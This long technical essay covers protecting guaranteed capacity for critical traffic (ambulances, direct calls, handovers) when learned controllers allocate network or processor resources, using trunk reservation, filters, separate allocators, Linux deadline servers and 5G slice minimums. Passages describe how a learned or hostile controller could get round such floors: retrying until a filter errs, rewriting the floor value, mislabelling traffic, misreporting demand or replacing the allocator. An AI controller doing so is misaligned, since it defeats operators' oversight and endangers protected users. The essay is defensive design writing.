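*Dynamic Alternative Routing* (Gibbens, Kelly and Key, 1988) gives two ways to choose the size of *r*. One minimises lost revenue and counts a detoured call as worth half a direct one, because a detour uses two circuits. An operator needs a forecast of detoured traffic to use this method, and a new or retrained router could make the forecast wrong.

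Their other method needs no such forecast. Let *B*₀ be the blocking of direct calls when there are no detours, and let *B*(*r*) be their blocking when detoured traffic grows without limit. The operator picks a factor *K* and uses the smallest *r* for which

*B*(*r*) ≤ *K* × *B*₀

With *K* = 2, for example, even an endless flood of detoured calls can at most double the blocking of direct calls.

The formula for *B*(*r*) follows from counting free circuits. In the flood, a detoured call is always waiting, and it takes a circuit as soon as more than *r* are free. The number of free circuits therefore stays between 0 and *r*. Let *p*ₖ be the fraction of time that exactly *k* circuits are free. With time measured in average call lengths, each call in progress ends at a rate of 1.

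The link goes from *k* free circuits to *k* − 1 when a direct call arrives, which happens at rate *A*. It goes from *k* − 1 back to *k* when one of the *C* − *k* + 1 calls in progress ends. Over a long period these two changes must happen equally often, so

*A* *p*ₖ = (*C* − *k* + 1) *p*ₖ₋₁

This gives *p*₁ = (*C*/*A*) *p*₀, then *p*₂ = (*C*/*A*)((*C* − 1)/*A*) *p*₀, and so on up to *p*ᵣ. The fractions add up to 1. The link refuses direct calls only when no circuit is free, so *B*(*r*) equals *p*₀, and dividing by *p*₀ gives

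1/*B*(*r*) = Σ (*k* = 0 to *r*) Π (*j* = 0 to *k* − 1) (*C* − *j*)/*A*

where the product for *k* = 0 counts as 1. If the sum ran all the way to *k* = *C*, this would be Erlang's formula for a link without detours.

Take a link with 100 circuits and a direct load of 84.06 erlangs, which on its own gives 1% blocking. With no reserve the sum is just 1, so blocking is 100% and the flood shuts out direct calls completely. With one reserved circuit the sum is 1 + 100/84.06 = 2.19, and blocking falls to 46%. Larger reserves give these results:

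| Reserve *r* | Worst-case blocking of direct calls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 5 | 10.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% |
| 15 | 2.2% |
| 17 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 1.5% |

For *K* = 2 the limit is 2%. A reserve of 16 gives 2.01%, just over the limit, so the operator needs 17. The operator needs 20 for a stricter *K* of 1.5, and only 13 for a *K* of 3.

A reserve of 17 circuits out of 100 is much larger than the half a dozen that Gibbens and Turner mention, because it serves a different purpose. A small reserve keeps the whole network out of the jammed state. The larger one guarantees a set level of service for direct calls on a particular link, even if every other exchange keeps sending detoured calls over it.

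Direct calls use the reserved circuits, so they aren't always idle. In the worst case, the link has about 11 free circuits on average, and detoured calls occupy about 7. With no detours, about 17 would be free. The loss from idle capacity depends on how demand changes, but the reserve on this link still leaves some room for detours.

Gibbens and colleagues found that overall performance depends little on the exact size of the reserve, provided it is not too small. They also simulated a 14-exchange network at loads from 5% below plan to 10% above it. The results agreed well with their analytical model of DAR, even when the network lost only 0.03% of calls.

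### Why the choice of router does not matter

A comparison of two links shows that a router can do no more harm by sending detoured calls only at the worst moments than by sending a flood of them.

We can compare the real link with an imaginary one that has the same number of circuits, the same reserve, and the same direct calls. The real link gets detoured calls when the router sends them, while the imaginary link takes one whenever the rule allows. Both links start with the same number of calls, and we pair each call on the real link with one on the imaginary link so that the two end together.

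The real link can then never have more calls in progress than the imaginary one. A direct call adds one to each link unless the imaginary link is already full, in which case the real link cannot exceed it. When a paired call ends, both links lose one. When an unpaired call ends, only the imaginary link loses one, and it had more calls than the real link beforehand. A detour can enter the real link only when more than *r* circuits are free there. The imaginary link never has more than *r* free, so it must have at least one more call than the real link, and the new call can pair with one of its unpaired calls.

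So whenever the real link refuses a direct call, the imaginary link refuses it too. The share of direct calls refused is therefore at most *B*(*r*), whatever rule the router follows. This holds for DAR, for a neural network and for an attacker who has taken control of the routing, even if the router could predict when direct calls will arrive.

The pairing works only if a new detoured call is as likely to end in the next minute as a call already in progress. This is true if call lengths are exponentially distributed with the same average for direct and detoured calls, and if the router cannot tell which calls will be long.

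Trunk reservation limits the probability that a direct call fails, and this limit depends on the behaviour of callers as well as on the rule. It does not guarantee a fixed number of circuits at any given moment, whereas the floor at the base station gives the ambulances a definite number of blocks in every slot.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

A hostile or badly trained router could most easily exploit the assumption about call length. If detoured calls never ended, they would gradually fill 83 of the 100 circuits, leaving 17 for direct calls. At a direct load of 84.06 erlangs, about 80% of direct calls would then be blocked, even though the rule had refused every detour it was supposed to refuse. Kelly's 1989 paper notes that unequal call lengths have less predictable effects under trunk reservation than in networks without it.

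A limit on the number of detoured calls in progress avoids this problem. If a link carries at most 4 detoured calls at once, direct calls always have at least 96 circuits, and their blocking stays just under 2% however long the detours last. But detours can then never use more than 4 circuits, compared with an average of 7 in a flood under the reserve of 17. An operator who doesn't trust the router to send calls of ordinary length should probably choose the limit anyway.

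If the direct load is 10% above the planned 84.06 erlangs, the reserve of 17 gives worst-case blocking of about 4.5%. Blocking would be 3.7% even without any detours, so most of the increase comes from the direct callers. The detours still cannot double the blocking, but the operator misses the 2% target and can meet it only by adding circuits.

It is reasonable to assume that ordinary calls arrive randomly and independently, but not calls to a televised vote. When detoured calls flood the link with a reserve of 17, it never has more than 17 circuits free, so if 30 direct calls arrive at the same instant, it must refuse at least 13. The formula gives an average over a long period, not a limit for the worst minute.

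Detoured calls tend to arrive in bunches, because a link sends out detours only while it is full. Nguyen (1991), in *On the Optimality of Trunk Reservation in Overflow Processes*, looks for the admission policy that earns the most when one of two customer types is overflow of this kind. The bunching matters for efficiency, but the worst-case limit on direct blocking holds for any pattern of detours.

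Finally, the rule works only if calls are correctly labelled as direct or detoured. If a fault labels 20 erlangs of detoured traffic as direct, those calls can use the reserve, and worst-case blocking rises from 1.8% to about 10.4%. With enough mislabelled calls, blocking approaches 100%. Whoever assigns the labels can therefore defeat the rule, so the operator has no guarantee if the learned router assigns them.

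### Guard channels for calls on the move

Mobile networks use the same rule to protect a call that moves from one cell to another. If the new cell has no free channel, the call drops in the middle of a conversation, which most people find worse than failing to start one. The operator can keep a few guard channels in each cell for these handovers. The cell accepts a new call only if more than *g* channels are free, but it accepts a handover whenever any channel is free. In another version, a handover that finds every channel busy waits briefly for one while the old cell still covers the phone. (Emergency calls also get priority in mobile networks, by other means.)

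The same formula applies, with handovers in place of direct calls. A cell with 20 channels and a handover load of 5 erlangs needs few guard channels, because the protected load is small. With one guard channel, handovers fail at most 20% of the time, however many people try to start new calls. The limit falls to about 5% with two guard channels and 1.3% with three.

A phone may move to another cell during a call, so it can hold a channel for less time than the call lasts. *Queueing and Traffic in Cellular Radio*, a Caltech thesis, compares a simulated cellular system with an analytical model and concludes that an exponential distribution may not be too unrealistic for this holding time. The thesis also derives admission policies that protect handovers.

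The handover load is harder to treat as fixed. A new call accepted in one cell becomes a handover when the caller drives into the next cell, so accepting more new calls also increases the handover load. If that load doubles to 10 erlangs in the example, the limit with three guard channels rises from 1.3% to 7.3%.

A learned controller that adjusts handover settings, as Mavenir's agents do, can also change the handover load directly. An operator who uses guard channels alongside such a controller would need either a separate limit on the handovers the controller can cause or enough guard channels for the highest handover load the settings allow.

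## Enforcing the floor outside the learned controller

The reserve on a telephone link works because the link applies it, whatever request the router sends. An operator who installs a learned controller has to decide where to put the equivalent limit. It can be a penalty in the controller's training, a filter that corrects each proposed action, or a separate allocator whose settings the controller cannot change. All three can express "20 blocks for the ambulances", but each requires the operator to trust something very different.

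### A penalty in the training reward

A penalty reduces the controller's reward when there is a shortfall. A stricter version trains the controller to maximise its reward while keeping the average shortfall below a limit. Researchers have used this version for controllers that divide capacity among slices of a mobile network.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods control a statistical measure and generally permit failures in individual runs. Suppose the budget allows an average shortfall of 0.2 blocks per slot. The controller can stay within that budget by withholding all 20 blocks in one slot out of 100, which would barely affect the ambulances, or by withholding them for 36 seconds in a row once an hour.

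Oh and colleagues compared methods on a simulated car that had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, or circle quickly inside a square wall. One program trained with a limit on violations. Another had no such limit, but each attempt ended at the first violation, so the program lost all later reward. Both kept hitting things during training and had more violations than programs that trained behind a filter.

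If a reward penalty enforces the floor, the operator has to trust that the training situations resemble the live ones, that the penalty covers every shortfall that matters, and that training has converged. Each time the controller is retrained, the operator has to reconsider all three assumptions.

### A filter on each action

A filter sits between the controller and the equipment. The usual kind leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*). The one-line rule at the base station is a filter of this kind.

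That filter is simple because one bad time slot does not limit what the station can do in the next. A filter for a train is harder to design, since the train can still be within its limit when it is already too late to brake. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if the system can still be kept within its limits from then on.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the train as an example. It is at position *x* with speed *v* and must stop before point *e*. Every *T* seconds, a learned driver chooses between accelerating at rate *A* and braking at rate *B*. The filter allows acceleration only if

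*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*

The first three terms give the train's position after it accelerates for a full cycle, and the last term gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with *A* = 0.5 m/s², *B* = 1 m/s² and *T* = 1 s, the train needs about 230 metres of clear track.

A computer-checked proof can show that this train never passes *e*, but only if the model of the train is right. If wet rails cut the braking rate to 0.8 m/s², the train needs about 283 metres to stop and can overrun *e* by more than 50 metres. Feng and colleagues start with cautious bounds on such unknown quantities and tighten them as measurements come in. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability.

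The filter also needs a reliable way to check safety. In the car experiments, one filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the car could stop safely. It recorded no violations in either task over five training runs. Another filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It reduced violations but did not eliminate them, because the network's estimates were only approximate. Exact methods exist, but Oh and colleagues note that they do not scale beyond six continuous variables, and the simulator had more than 40.

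Oh and colleagues also proved that a controller trained behind a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when it has to, can do as well in the long run as the best safe controller. The proof assumes that the system starts in a safe state and that its behaviour does not change over time, which is unrealistic for a live network. Still, it helps explain why video lost 12 blocks in the opening example: the loss came from the requirement itself, and any controller that met the ambulances' needs would have had to take those blocks from video.

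Retries can defeat a filter that tests proposals one at a time. The draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that wrongly approves 5% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent and the controller may try again after each refusal, the chance that a harmful action gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the controller isn't hostile, because many planning programs retry routinely.

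They solve this by fixing the whole set of acceptable actions before looking at any proposal. With the worst possible controller, the chance of executing a harmful proposal then equals the chance that the set contains one. At the base station, the set consists of every split that gives the ambulances at least min(*d*, *F*) blocks. None of these splits breaks the floor, so the controller can't break it by retrying, however many times it tries.

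The result holds only if the controller has no other route to the equipment and no influence over the set. Wan and colleagues call this a no-bypass condition.

They also prove a limit on every filter. If two situations look identical to the filter but call for different decisions, its chance of approving something harmful in one plus its chance of refusing something useful in the other is at least 1. For example, if the base station cannot tell whether the ambulances have data waiting, it must either keep 20 blocks free all the time or accept that video will sometimes occupy those blocks when an ambulance needs them.

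### A separate allocator

An allocator makes the division itself and treats the controller's output as advice. In each slot it does the following:

1. Measure the capacity *C* and the protected class's demand *d*, without asking the controller for either.
2. Grant the protected class *g* = min(*d*, *F*), the smaller of its demand and its floor.
3. Read the share *p* that the controller proposes for the protected class, between 0 and 1. If the proposal is late, missing or meaningless, use a stored default.
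4. Give the protected class that share of the remaining capacity, up to its demand.
5. Give whatever is left to everyone else.

The protected class receives

*x* = min(*d*, *g* + *p*(*C* − *g*))

If the capacity is 100, ambulances have a floor of 20 and a demand of 30, and the proposed split is 2% for ambulances and 98% for video, the ambulances first get 20, then 2% of the remaining 80, which is 1.6. Their total is 21.6, compared with 2 without the allocator. A station that can only assign whole blocks would round this to 21 or 22. With several protected classes, step 2 repeats for each one, and the floors must not add up to more than the capacity.

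The earlier one-line rule would have given the ambulances exactly 20. The difference is small here, but it matters for training because under that rule every proposal from 0 to 20 blocks produces the same result, so the controller gets no signal about which is better. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and report that researchers often counter it with a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Under the allocator, any change in *p* changes the outcome until the ambulances have all they need.

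A controller trained with the allocator in place can still reach any split above the floor. To give the ambulances 28 blocks, it proposes 10%. A controller trained without the allocator would propose 28% for the same goal, and the ambulances would get all 30 blocks they asked for. This doesn't harm the ambulances, but it takes blocks that video could have used, so it is better to train the controller with the allocator running.

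| Place of the limit | Guarantee for the protected class | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | None in any single slot | Training data or simulator, reward, trained network |
| Filter on each action | The limit holds while the filter's model is right | Model, sensors, filter code, absence of a bypass |
| Separate allocator | At least min(*d*, *F*) in every slot | Measurements of demand and capacity, traffic labels, allocator code, everyone who can change *F* |

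A filter can be as reliable as an allocator if it is equally simple and well isolated. But it is often a few lines of code in the same program as the neural network, where a fault in one can damage the other.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a stronger separation on a single chip. They used a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated machines. One side runs the neural network under Linux, and the other runs the safety functions and controls the sensors and motors. Engineers set each side's access rights in advance, and the hypervisor enforces them while the system runs.

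The design was tested on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. Its safe side switches to a simpler controller when it detects danger. This is a fallback rather than a floor, but an allocator that enforces a floor could run there in the same way. The separation also helps with timing. Neural networks on graphics processors take highly variable amounts of time to produce an output, and an allocator on the safe side can use its stored default instead of waiting.

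### Rules learned from past failures

Another approach is to find the cases where a controller fails and add rules for them. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that does this automatically.

REGUARD searches for network conditions in which a learned controller does badly and another method does well. Bad results alone do not show that the controller is at fault, because no controller can do well when the network is down. A second learning program varies the network conditions step by step, and REGUARD runs the controller and several established methods under the same conditions. The program is rewarded for widening the performance gap between the controller and the best of the other methods.

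The researchers tested Pensieve, which picks video quality, Sage, which sets sending rates, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. They found realistic conditions in which each lost 43–64% of the achievable performance. In one case with a fast link and occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a conventional method. When Park failed, it sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

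REGUARD then compares each failed run with the successful one and turns the differences into rules. For example, one rule for Park flags a small incoming job when slow server 1 has a backlog and fast server 9 has room. Further rules steer such jobs towards the fast servers. The first set of rules cut the gaps by 79–85% without retraining and slightly improved performance under normal conditions, whereas retraining on difficult cases often made normal performance worse.

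The researchers also searched again for failures in the protected controllers, which is a tougher test. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, the average gap the search could find was 3.8% for Sage, down from 63.8%. For Park it was 2.4%. (The paper gives Park's starting gap as 43.5% in one place and 33.5% in another.)

These are large improvements, but such rules are not a floor. REGUARD changes the controller's action only when the current state matches a pattern from an earlier failure. For Sage, a matching rule moves the action by a fixed step, which may not be enough.

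Suppose a search at the base station showed that the controller starves ambulances when the video queue is long, and the resulting rule gives them 5 extra blocks in that case. If the controller assigned them 3 blocks while the queue was long, they would get 8 in total, well short of 20. If it assigned them none while the queue was short, the rule would add nothing.

Hè and colleagues prove that the worst possible gap is at least as large as the one their search finds, and that the search comes close to the worst gap if both it and the comparison methods are good enough. This guarantee is a lower bound, but a floor needs an upper limit on the harm. Learned rules and this kind of search still work well with a floor, because the rules can improve the division above it and the search can look for bugs in the allocator.

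### The processor floor in Linux

Linux offers a working example of a floor under an untrusted scheduler. It runs real-time tasks, such as audio services, ahead of ordinary programs. If a real-time task never pauses, ordinary programs get no processor time, including those an administrator would need to stop the task.

For years Linux kept real-time tasks off the processor for 5% of the time. As LWN explains, this left the processor idle when no other program was ready to run. Linux 6.12 introduced a replacement, the deadline server, according to Phoronix's *Linux 6.12 Scheduler Code Adds SCHED_DEADLINE Servers & Complete EEVDF*. It reserves the same 50 ms in each second for ordinary programs but holds back real-time tasks only when those programs need the time.

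The server waits until 950 ms into the second, the last moment at which it can still deliver the 50 ms. Time that ordinary programs have already had counts towards the 50 ms. If they have had less than that, the server runs them ahead of real-time tasks to make up the difference. This saves capacity but still allows the 1.9-second gap calculated earlier.

Linux also lets administrators replace the ordinary scheduler while the machine is running. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* states that the system keeps its integrity whatever the loaded scheduler does. If the scheduler makes an error or leaves a runnable task waiting too long, a watchdog removes it and the default scheduler takes over. These loadable schedulers are mostly hand-written. The documentation's examples include a simple queue and a five-level priority scheme, but none is learned. The kernel can remove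 a scheduler regardless of how it works, though, so a learned one could run under the same protection.

The watchdog is a fallback controller, like the failsafes in the joint guidance of December 2025, and it acts only after a task has waited. It can also attribute a stall to the wrong program. Righi (2025), in *Add a deadline server for sched_ext tasks*, reported that real-time tasks were starving tasks under loadable schedulers because the deadline server covered only the ordinary scheduler. In his example, a system task waited just over five seconds behind a program that draws windows on the screen. Users mistook such stalls for bugs in the loaded scheduler, which could do nothing about them. Righi's patch added a second server that reserves 50 ms of each second for tasks under loadable schedulers.

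Even a small enforcement mechanism can have bugs. In September 2025, Stultz reported in *sched/deadline* that background work had been stuck for 42 seconds during a stress test on a two-processor virtual machine. In the discussion that followed, Zijlstra explained that an earlier change had made the server give up the rest of its time for that second if it found no ordinary program ready to run, even for an instant. A program that paused briefly and often could therefore run only once per second.

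Zijlstra's (2025) fix in *sched/deadline* lets the server stop and resume with the time it has left. The fix reached the kernel's urgent branch nine days after the first report. A later repair to the same code brought the fault back, and developers had to fix it again, according to another patch under *sched/deadline*. The allocator described above would have a similar fault if it measured demand once a second and one of those measurements came while the ambulances' queue was empty.

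Another *sched/deadline* patch describes the opposite error. On a slow processor core, the kernel could deduct only about 0.24 ms from the server's allowance for every 50 ms it ran. At that rate, the server could run for more than ten seconds before using it up, while real-time tasks waited.

In 2026, developers also debated whether to hold unused reservations. In January, Righi proposed keeping both servers' reservations permanently active because it was simpler. By May, Righi (2026) was arguing against this in *sched_ext*. Other tasks can borrow the unused time, but the kernel still counts it as reserved when deciding whether to admit new tasks with guaranteed time, so 5% of the processor is unavailable for new guarantees when no loadable scheduler is running.

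His new patch would release the reservation of an inactive scheduler. Another task could then claim the time before the scheduler comes back. The patch therefore secures the reservation before switching to a loaded scheduler, and refuses to switch if there is no room. When switching back, it swaps the two reservations in one step, so that no other task can take the time in between. An operator who releases an unused floor elsewhere needs the same precaution. Otherwise, the station could promise the ambulances' capacity to someone else while they are away.

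### Write access

Every guarantee here depends on *F* being fixed. If the controller can set *F* to zero, the inequality *x* ≥ min(*d*, *F*) still holds but guarantees nothing. The controller may learn to do this by trial and error, without any hostile intent, if lowering a number in a settings file raises its reward.

Read access is much less dangerous than write access. The proof by Wan and colleagues covers controllers that can see the system's true state, the measurement noise and the set of acceptable actions. Such a controller still cannot do worse than the set allows, as long as it cannot change or bypass the set.

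In Linux, an administrator can change the deadline server's allowance by writing to a file. According to a comment in Zijlstra's patch, an allowance of zero turns the server off. The Linux kernel documentation warns that changing such settings can make the system unstable, and assumes that administrators "know what they're doing". A loadable scheduler usually starts from a program with administrator rights, which could turn the server off. The learning part of a learned scheduler should therefore run without those rights and pass its suggestions to a small trusted program.

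A controller that cannot change the floor's value may still be able to get around it. If it reports the ambulances' demand, it can report zero. If it labels traffic, it can label video as ambulance traffic, and if it installs software updates, it can replace the allocator. An operator should therefore list every account and program that can change the floor, the measurements, the labels or the allocator's code, and check that the controller cannot use any of them. A person still needs write access for emergencies and repairs, preferably through a separate account whose changes are logged.

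### What safety standards and the AI Act require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has long required this kind of separation. Under its second edition (2010), engineers may leave an ordinary control system outside the safety case only if it is separate from and independent of the safety systems. They must also assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An operator can therefore use a learned controller that nobody can certify, but the safety system has to handle its failures.

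If safety and non-safety software share a computer, the standard treats all of it as safety software unless the engineers can show that faults in one part cannot harm the other. This means showing that one program cannot overwrite another's data or take the processor time it needs. The second condition amounts to a floor on processor time.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, applies these ideas to AI. It classifies AI by its role in the system. In usage level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. In level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated it and constrained its behaviour. Engineers who put a scheduler above a separate allocator would be aiming for level D, but the scheduler would probably fall into level C if it also chose the ambulances' transmission rate.

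As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025 and will have parts on requirements, guidance and examples.

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital describes these components more narrowly, as ones that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function.

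The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, human oversight and adequate robustness. It lets providers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, but it doesn't require a separate allocator or a minimum for any class of user. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

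It is unclear whether a learned scheduler would count as a safety component. It might meet the second half of the definition if its failure could cut off ambulances. A reliable floor would strengthen the argument that the scheduler's failure does not endanger anyone. The floor is a fixed rule written by people, which the Act does not treat as AI, so the operator would not have to certify it under the Act.

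## Minimum shares for critical traffic in mobile networks

Mobile networks already have a standard setting that resembles the ambulances' floor. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, lets an operator give each slice a minimum share of a base station's radio resources. Specification TS 28.541, published in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; 5G Network Resource Model (NRM)* (2025), defines this minimum. Whether it works as a floor depends on which programs can change it, and even if it does, an emergency call needs more than radio capacity.

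### The dedicated, minimum and maximum share

The operator can set three percentages for a slice. Other slices cannot use the dedicated share, even when it is idle. The minimum share includes the dedicated share plus capacity that the slice can use whenever it needs to, and that other slices can use the rest of the time. The maximum share limits how much the slice can use in total. Between the minimum and the maximum, the slice competes with other slices for capacity and has no guarantee of getting it.

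A 5G carrier 100 MHz wide usually has 273 PRBs. Suppose the operator gives the ambulances' slice a 5% dedicated, 20% minimum and 60% maximum share, or 13.65, 54.6 and 163.8 PRBs. A scheduler can only assign whole PRBs in a slot, so this example rounds the two guarantees up and the cap down, to 14, 55 and 163. The ambulances have 14 PRBs that nobody else can use, 41 that others may borrow, and up to 108 more if available. The table shows the result when the other slices have enough traffic to fill any capacity they get.

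| PRBs the ambulances need | PRBs they receive | PRBs left for other slices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 259 |
| 10 | 10 | 259 |
| 40 | 40 | 233 |
| 100 | 55 to 100 | 173 to 218 |
| 200 | 55 to 163 | 110 to 218 |

With no ambulance traffic, 14 PRBs stand idle, about 5% of the carrier. When the ambulances need 100 PRBs, they are guaranteed 55, and a learned scheduler could decide whether they get the other 45. In a large emergency, the cap limits the ambulances to 163 PRBs even if the rest of the cell is quiet, so an operator might prefer to leave their maximum at the default of 100%.

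*Optimized Radio Resource Management for 5G Network Slicing*, a patent application, describes a scheduler that first allocates the dedicated part of each slice's minimum share, then the rest of that minimum, and then lets all traffic share what remains.

The minimum shares on one carrier must not add up to more than 100%. Suppose three slices had minimums of 20%, 50% and 40%. When all three were busy, they would need about 300 PRBs, but the carrier has only 273, so at least one guarantee would fail. The maximum shares may add up to more than 100%, because a cap doesn't guarantee any resources. Minimums that add up to exactly 100% can still slightly exceed the carrier's capacity in a single slot if they are rounded up to whole PRBs. For example, five slices with 20% each, all rounded up to 55 PRBs, would need 275.

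An operator therefore has to check that the network can meet a new minimum before promising it, as admission control does for new calls. In the trial described in ETSI's *ZSM PoC 13 Final Report*, a management program tests whether a requested slice is feasible and reserves radio resources only if it is.

Equipment makers must support the minimum and the maximum, but the dedicated share is optional. Lacking one hardly matters for PRBs, because a borrowed PRB is free again in the next slot. But the percentages can also apply to the number of connected users and to data bearers, the connections that carry a user's traffic (machine-readable settings, 3GPP 2020). A connected user can hold a borrowed place for minutes. For these resources, the operator needs either a dedicated share or a way to disconnect borrowers.

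The default minimum is 0%, so a slice has no floor until someone sets one. A 20% minimum can still protect less than it seems to. Uplink and downlink can have separate minimums, and ambulances that send patient data need one on the uplink. A single minimum can also cover several slices as a group, and one busy slice may then use all of it.

The definition doesn't give a period over which to measure the percentage. If a supplier averaged it over a second, the ambulances could go without PRBs for more than a second and the base station would still comply. Nokia told 3GPP in *Add note for RRMPolicy* (2021) that the use of these percentages in call processing "was not clear" and that suppliers might implement them inconsistently. 3GPP's text now has a note that the resources "could be reserved or allocated" for requests such as a user connection, which still leaves much unspecified. An operator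 can test its own equipment by filling a test cell with video and measuring how many PRBs the protected slice gets in each slot.

### Which programs can change the minimum

An open radio access network, or O-RAN, splits the base station into parts that different suppliers can provide, and adds standard places to run control programs. *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these places for one learned controller, so its design is a convenient guide to them.

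| Place | How often it acts | What a learned program there can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time controller, part of the operator's management system | Every second or more slowly | Set budgets and policies for whole slices; its programs go by the name rApps |
| Near-real-time controller | Every 10 ms to 1 second | Assign PRBs and power to users; its programs go by the name xApps |
| Distributed unit of the base station | Every slot, here 0.5 ms | Carry out the assignment |

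The rApps send their policies to the near-real-time controller over the A1 interface. The xApps control the base station over the E2 interface. Measurements flow back over E2 and over O1, the management interface.

The management system sets the three percentages. According to 3GPP's *Handling of Slice Resources*, base stations report how much of each kind of share the slices use, and the management system may update the settings in response. ETSI lists all three as writable. An rApp runs inside the management system, so it is the learned program most likely to have permission to change them. The O-RAN Alliance's specification for control over the E2 interface also defines a PRB quota per slice with the same three percentages, so an xApp can change them if the base station supports that action.

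A minimum share works as a fixed floor only if the learned program cannot change it. Suppose an rApp is rewarded for total throughput, and ambulances used three PRBs on average last month. Based on that average, the rApp lowers their minimum from 20% to 2%, which is 6 PRBs. If a coach then crashes and the ambulances need 50 PRBs, they can be 44 short even though the base station enforces the new minimum correctly. The rApp may raise the minimum again, but only after it receives measurements of the congestion and its next decision is due.

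The program can do similar damage without changing the ambulances' minimum. If it raises the minimum for video to 90%, the two minimums add up to 110%, and a base station that accepts the change cannot meet both. So the operator has to restrict write access to every slice's minimum. The operator could reasonably keep the ambulances' 20% under a separate management account and let the rApp set the other minimums as long as they total no more than 80%. The base station should run the same check, because requests from rApps and xApps both reach it.

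Slices with separate PRBs can still depend on the same processor, memory and scheduling program, because TS 38.300, 3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network, leaves the isolation of hardware and software to the implementation. If a neural network in the scheduling program uses up the processor time, the ambulances may get nothing, even though their 20% is still in the settings. An operator who wants the stronger separation described in the previous section, with the safety functions in an isolated machine, has to ask the supplier for it.

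### What an emergency call needs besides PRBs

AT&T runs FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, under a 25-year contract signed with a federal authority in 2017. The network has its own 20 MHz of spectrum, Band 14, which AT&T's other customers may use when responders don't need it. Police, fire and ambulance crews have priority over other customers and can push them off a full cell. FirstNet therefore relies more on spectrum and priority than on a percentage per slice. The steps below come from the 3GPP standards and apply both to a paramedic on FirstNet and to an ambulance slice in the 273-PRB cell. Suppose the paramedic is calling from a packed stadium.

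The call can fail before the phone transmits anything. An overloaded cell broadcasts a barring factor between 0 and 1. An ordinary phone draws a random number and goes ahead only if the number is below the factor. Otherwise it waits for a few seconds or several minutes. With a factor of 0.2, four out of five attempts have to wait. The operator can exempt emergency calls and users with a special access identity, which 3GPP reserves for groups such as the emergency services. Without the exemption, a PRB minimum doesn't help, because a barred phone sends no request and the base station registers no demand from it. In the one-line rule, *d* is then zero and the floor looks fully met.

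Next, the phone has to request access from the base station. It sends one of up to 64 short signals, chosen at random, and phones that choose the same one at the same moment can block each other. If the paramedic's phone and 39 others each choose from 64 signals at once, the chance that at least one other phone chooses the same signal as the paramedic's is about 46%. 3GPP allows separate settings for groups of slices at this step, which can keep the paramedic's phone from competing with the crowd's phones for the same signals. A phone uses these settings only if the network has sent it the group its slice belongs to.

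Then the base station decides whether to admit the connection. A 20% minimum for PRBs does not reserve a place among the connected users, so the operator has to set a separate minimum for connected users. If the cell is full, the paramedic may still connect by pre-emption, in which the base station drops another connection, such as a low-ranked video stream, to make room. Each connection has a rank from 1 to 15 and two marks, which show whether it may displace others and whether others may displace it.

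Pre-emption works only when there are lower-ranked users to displace. At a major incident, most users on the cell may be responders of the same rank, and pre-emption then cannot help. Ranks also differ from place to place. 3GPP's *Dynamic policy control* leaves priority and pre-emption for emergency services to national regulation and the operator's policy.

The minimum share applies only at scheduling, the last radio step. By then the paramedic's phone has a connection and data waiting, and the base station guarantees the phone's slice up to 55 PRBs per slot. The data must then cross the link from the base station, the core network and the equipment at the other end, and the radio reservation does not reserve capacity in any of these.

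The percentages apply to slices, so a member of the public who calls an emergency number gets the protected share only if the operator has set its core network to place emergency calls in the protected slice.

Learned programs could also affect some of the earlier steps. An rApp that adjusts barring factors to relieve congestion would need its own fixed rule that it may never bar emergency access. Otherwise, it could keep ambulances off the network even if the operator had protected their PRBs.

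### Learned slice controllers that promise guarantees

Several research groups have designed learned controllers that are supposed to protect urgent traffic by themselves. All the results here come from simulations.

In *SliceFed*, Mohammadi, Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues (2026) simulated seven base stations with ten users each. A controller at each station divides 20 MHz among three slices, one each for broadband, sensors and urgent messages, which have a deadline of 1 ms. The stations periodically average their neural networks, so they learn from each other without exchanging user data. During training, each controller loses reward when urgent messages are late or when it interferes too much with its neighbours, and the penalty grows while violations continue.

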